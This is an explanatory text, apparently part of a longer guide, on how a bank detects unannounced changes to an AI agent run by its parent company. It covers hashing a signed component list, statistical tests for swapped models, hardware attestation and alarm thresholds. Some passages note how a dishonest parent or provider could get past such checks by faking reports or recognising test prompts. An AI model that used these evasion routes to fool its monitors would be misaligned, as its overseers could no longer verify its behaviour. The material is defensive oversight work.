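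## Detecting configuration changes that nobody announced

The bank can refuse version 32 only if it knows that version 32 exists. If an employee of the parent edits the running agent directly, the bank's files still contain the signed version 31 and its log still records "Version 31", but the agent is no longer the one the bank tested. *RIVA* (2026), a research system for cloud computing, checks for this kind of mismatch, called configuration drift, between deployed resources and their written specification.

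Drift here means an unannounced change to the agent itself. It excludes announced updates, which the bank can test first, and changes in the agent's work. If customers withdraw more cash in December, an unchanged agent will request smaller transfers to the parent, so unusual payments alone don't prove that anyone has altered the agent. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents, keeps a separate record of normal behaviour for each of an agent's goals, so that a new task isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.

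The boundary between configuration and data is less clear for text that the agent looks up. Balances and invoices are data, but a treasury manual that the agent consults every evening has much the same effect as the prompt, so the bank should treat the manual as configuration.

### Where drift comes from

| Source | Example at the bank | Would comparing files reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | The parent shortens the text that tells the model when to use a tool | Yes |
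| Inherited permission | An administrator grants a permission to the agent's blueprint, and the agent inherits it | Yes, if the comparison includes the blueprint |
| Filter | The parent imposes a new version on all accounts | Yes |
| Substitute model | Some requests go to a cheaper model at busy times | Only if the parent's settings cause it |
| Document store | Someone replaces the treasury manual | Yes |
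| Stored memory | The agent saves a note that money owed by the parent counts as liquid | Yes, but the memory changes every day anyway |

An agent's tools often change. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the programs that provide the tools are called MCP servers. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Such changes can make an agent perform worse. When the researchers used a language model to make similar changes to 123 servers, GPT-5.4's task score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%.

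The public registry of MCP servers would not help a bank notice an edited tool description. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the registry's 72,606 version records and found that none contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) compared hashes of registry records over 89 days and found that the records of 75.2% of servers never changed, but those hashes don't cover tool descriptions, so the bank has to read the descriptions from the running tools.

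There is less evidence about model substitution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions that providers might switch to lighter models at peak times, but gives no example. A parent could also cause a switch by programming its agent to use a second model whenever the first is overloaded.

### Comparing the agent with a signed list

The bank can detect most of these changes by comparing the running agent with a list of its approved parts:

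1. When an officer approves version 31, the bank's software calculates a hash of every component, and the officer signs the list.
2. Before the agent's first tool call each evening, and at random times afterwards, the software reads the running components and calculates their hashes again.
3. If every hash matches, the gateway accepts the agent's calls. If one differs, the gateway refuses them and shows an officer the old and new text.
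4. The gateway adds the result to its log, so that the entry "Version 31" has evidence behind it.

The random checks matter because someone could otherwise edit the prompt just after the evening check and restore it before the next one. The software also has to ignore harmless differences, such as a new timestamp, that would otherwise change the hash. Memory needs separate treatment because it grows every day. The bank could hash each existing note and have an officer read the new ones, or clear the memory each morning if the agent can work without it.

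Suppose the comparison gives this result at 5.55pm one evening (the hashes are invented and cut to four characters):

| Component | Signed list | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and settings | 7c20 | 7c20 |
| Operator prompt | e19b | e19b |
| Description of the payment tool | 04fa | 04fa |
| Description of the supplier account tool | 52d8 | b604 |
| Permissions, including the blueprint's | 9a3e | 9a3e |
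| Filter | 3d71 | 3d71 |

The approved description of the supplier account tool was "Changes a supplier's account number. Use only after an officer has confirmed the new number." Somebody at the parent has deleted the second sentence, perhaps because another subsidiary confirms account numbers in a different system. A forged email could now lead the agent to pay a supplier's invoice of, say, £80,000 to a thief. Neither the £400m floor nor the £5m limit on group payments would stop this.

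Blocking that one tool may not be enough, because the model reads all the tool descriptions before it acts, and one tool's description can affect how it uses another tool. If the agent receives these descriptions through the bank's gateway, the gateway can send the approved text instead, and the agent can keep working.

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that helps detect unannounced configuration changes. The software hashes 18 configuration fields, including the prompt, tools, model and access level, keeps earlier versions, and flags any difference for an operator to review. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a standard component list for agents, tested such comparisons by making random changes, such as adding tools, removing approval steps or switching off logging. The comparison detected every change, which is unsurprising because software that compares two lists field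 by field can hardly miss a field that differs. It is harder to make sure that the list has a field for everything that matters.

For filters, AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* similarly advises customers who change a policy to check the effective policy afterwards for representative accounts below the level of the change. The effective policy is what applies to an account after AWS combines the policies from all the levels above it. In the invented group, the parent would make both the change and the check, and it might not choose the bank's account as a representative one. The bank doesn't know when the parent will change something, so it should read its own effective policy every evening. A new version of the parent's filter would then appear as a mismatch.

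### A list that the parent supplies

The comparison proves nothing if the parent supplies both the list and the report of what is running. The parent's software could keep reporting e19b for the prompt even if it sent the model different text. Quadri's design assumes a trusted operator who holds the secret key that protects the records. In its main example, a regional bank runs its own loan agents, so the bank is the operator. If the parent were the operator, it could change both the agent and the records.

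The bank should therefore calculate the original hashes from the copy it tested, and read the running components itself where possible. It can read the tools behind its own gateway, the permissions in its own tenant and the filter on its own account. According to Microsoft, sign-in policies on a blueprint apply to every agent created from it, so the bank needs to read the blueprint's settings too. But if the parent runs the agent, the bank can't directly read its prompt, model version or memory.

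Even an accurate list misses some changes, because the software behind a tool can change while its description stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test requests to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their version numbers had not changed. *ProbeID* detects such changes by comparing a tool's responses with trusted ones from the day it was approved. When the researchers replaced some of an agent's tools with altered copies, the method reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 to nine out of 16. It can't detect a tool that answers correctly while secretly copying the data to someone else.

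### Anthropic's three faults

Behaviour can also change inside the model provider's systems, where the customer has nothing to compare. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, although customers were still requesting the same model versions:

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests there, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.
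- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on some servers. Models then occasionally produced very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- **A compiler fault.** In the same week, new code exposed a hidden fault in the software that translates programs for the chips. As a result, the model sometimes failed to consider the most probable next word.

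Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic finished correcting the faults on 18 September and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day. This is the company's own account, but it is detailed and admits serious shortcomings.

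A bank using Sonnet 4 would have found every hash on its list unchanged throughout. Daily test questions might not have helped much at first. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a set of 20 questions has a 15% chance (1 − 0.992²⁰) of including at least one misrouted request. If 16% are misrouted, the chance is 97%. In fact the requests were not independent, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so one customer could have had repeated trouble while another had none. The rate also varied by platform, and on Amazon Bedrock it never exceeded 0.18%. The bank should therefore send its test questions by the same route as the agent's real work.

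### Daily test questions and false alarms

Fixed test questions separate drift from changes in the agent's work, because the customers and balances in them stay the same. But a model can answer the same question differently on two evenings even if nobody has changed anything. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, ran an unchanged financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. It met 123 of the 149 marking criteria on the fourth run and 105 on the fifth, its highest and lowest scores. A bank that treated a drop of ten criteria as a sign of drift would have investigated even though nothing had changed.

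The treasury agent should vary less, since its test questions can each have one correct payment. Suppose the bank sends it 20 questions every evening, and the approved version gets 1% of them wrong. The number of wrong answers that triggers an alarm makes a large difference:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms in 250 evenings | Chance of an alarm each evening if the agent gets 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
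| At least one wrong answer | About 45 | 88% |
| At least two | About four | 61% |
| At least three | One every four years | 32% |

Staff who investigate 45 false alarms a year will probably start to dismiss them, much as people approve familiar requests without thinking. A threshold of two seems reasonable for the bank. It would usually reveal a serious deterioration within two evenings, but would detect a rise from 1% to 3% on only 12% of evenings. The bank can look for smaller changes by combining results from several evenings. After 39 evenings it would have 780 answers, about as many as in its full test of a new release.

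The questions also have to resemble real work. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider that recognised a test could send it to the genuine model. A parent could do the same with the bank's questions. The bank's gateway could supply realistic dummy balances and discard the resulting payments, so that neither the agent nor the parent's software could easily spot a test. Some tests should run at the busiest times, because a test at 10am would miss a substitute model that the provider uses only in the evening.

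### Testing whether the model is the same

Test questions measure how well the agent works, but statistical tests can detect much smaller changes in the model behind an interface, often at very little cost.

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model calculates a probability for every possible token. Some providers return these probabilities with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities for the first token of the answer. They found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not disclosed. To avoid false alarms, they counted a shift only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the service's usual level, so they may have missed smaller changes.

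In controlled tests on 290 altered copies of five small models, an altered copy scored higher than an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The live results are less certain, because nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method also needs the probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them.

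*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, so that even a slight change in the model makes the same token come first every time. If both tokens have a probability of one half, an unchanged model still gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The probability of this happening on all of five such prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

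The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days, usually collecting three answers to each of five prompts a day, and found eight lasting changes. In one of them, the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one, a change it had listed in its public changelog. A customer who had not read the changelog would have received the new model under the old name.

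Both methods work poorly if the provider replaces the model for only a few requests. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested for this by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. They adjusted for legitimate differences in settings, such as the randomness of the output, then counted the answers that were still very surprising. They collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 apparently honest services. With 200 requests per test, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of these services and below 1% for 23 of them. If a provider replaced 10% of answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions.

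The test did much worse at detecting one closely related model, the previous release from the developer's own platform. When the answers were long, the test detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of them. The test also needs a full copy of the claimed model, so a bank could use it for an open-weight model but not for Claude or GPT.

None of these tests shows whether a change is harmful, so after a statistical alarm the bank should run its full set of test cases and stop the agent only if the results are bad.

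### Hardware attestation

Some processors can provide direct evidence of which software is running. They have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's administrators are not supposed to be able to read or change. Attestation is a signed statement from the processor about the software it has loaded there. The bank's token service could require one before it lets the parent's agent sign in:

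1. The service sends the parent's machine a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old statement.
2. The processor returns the number and a hash of the loaded software, and signs both with a key that comes from its manufacturer.
3. The service checks the signature and compares the hash with the bank's list.
4. If they match, the service encrypts a token so that only the software in the protected area can read it.

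Without attestation, the service can't distinguish the approved agent from another program that the parent wrote. If the attested hash also covers the prompt and the model's name, the bank can verify both even though the parent runs the machine.

Attestation proves that a genuine processor loaded particular software, but not that the software works well. If the bank had approved the prompt with the wrong definition of "liquid assets", that prompt would pass attestation every time. Attestation of the parent's machine also proves nothing about a rented model on the provider's servers, unless the provider offers attestation too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes such hardware as a possible way to prove model integrity, but points to trade-offs between security, performance and adoption by providers.

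A statement from the server with each answer, including a hash of the server's setup, might have helped with Anthropic's first fault, because those answers came from the wrong servers, which had a different setup. It would have been less useful for the other two faults. Each began with a change to the servers, but routine updates would also change the hash, so customers could not have told harmful changes from harmless ones.

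### When blocking does more harm than the change

If the gateway blocks the treasury agent over a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt, staff have to transfer cash manually for an evening. Blocking an agent that screens payments for fraud could let fraudulent payments through or hold up customers' payments. Automatic blocking also lets the parent stop the bank's agent by changing a single character in its prompt.

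Missing components are another problem. Liu and colleagues checked remote MCP servers weekly and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks. An agent that depended on such servers would stop often if the bank blocked it whenever a tool was missing.

The bank should therefore choose a response for each agent and each type of mismatch when it signs the list:

| What the bank finds | Treasury agent | Fraud-screening agent |
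|---|---|---|
| A prompt or tool description differs | Block it until an officer has read the change | Restore the approved text and keep it running |
| The agent has a new permission | Remove the permission | Remove the permission |
| The agent fails the daily questions | Cut its limit for group payments to £1m and repeat the test | Keep it running while staff check a sample of its decisions |
| A tool is missing | Do that part of the work by hand | Send the affected payments to staff |

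The bank can restore the approved text only if it has its own copy and controls what reaches the model. If the parent controls the prompt, the bank may have to let an unapproved version of the fraud-screening agent run for a while. An officer should make that decision and record the reason, and the permission should expire after a day unless the officer renews it.
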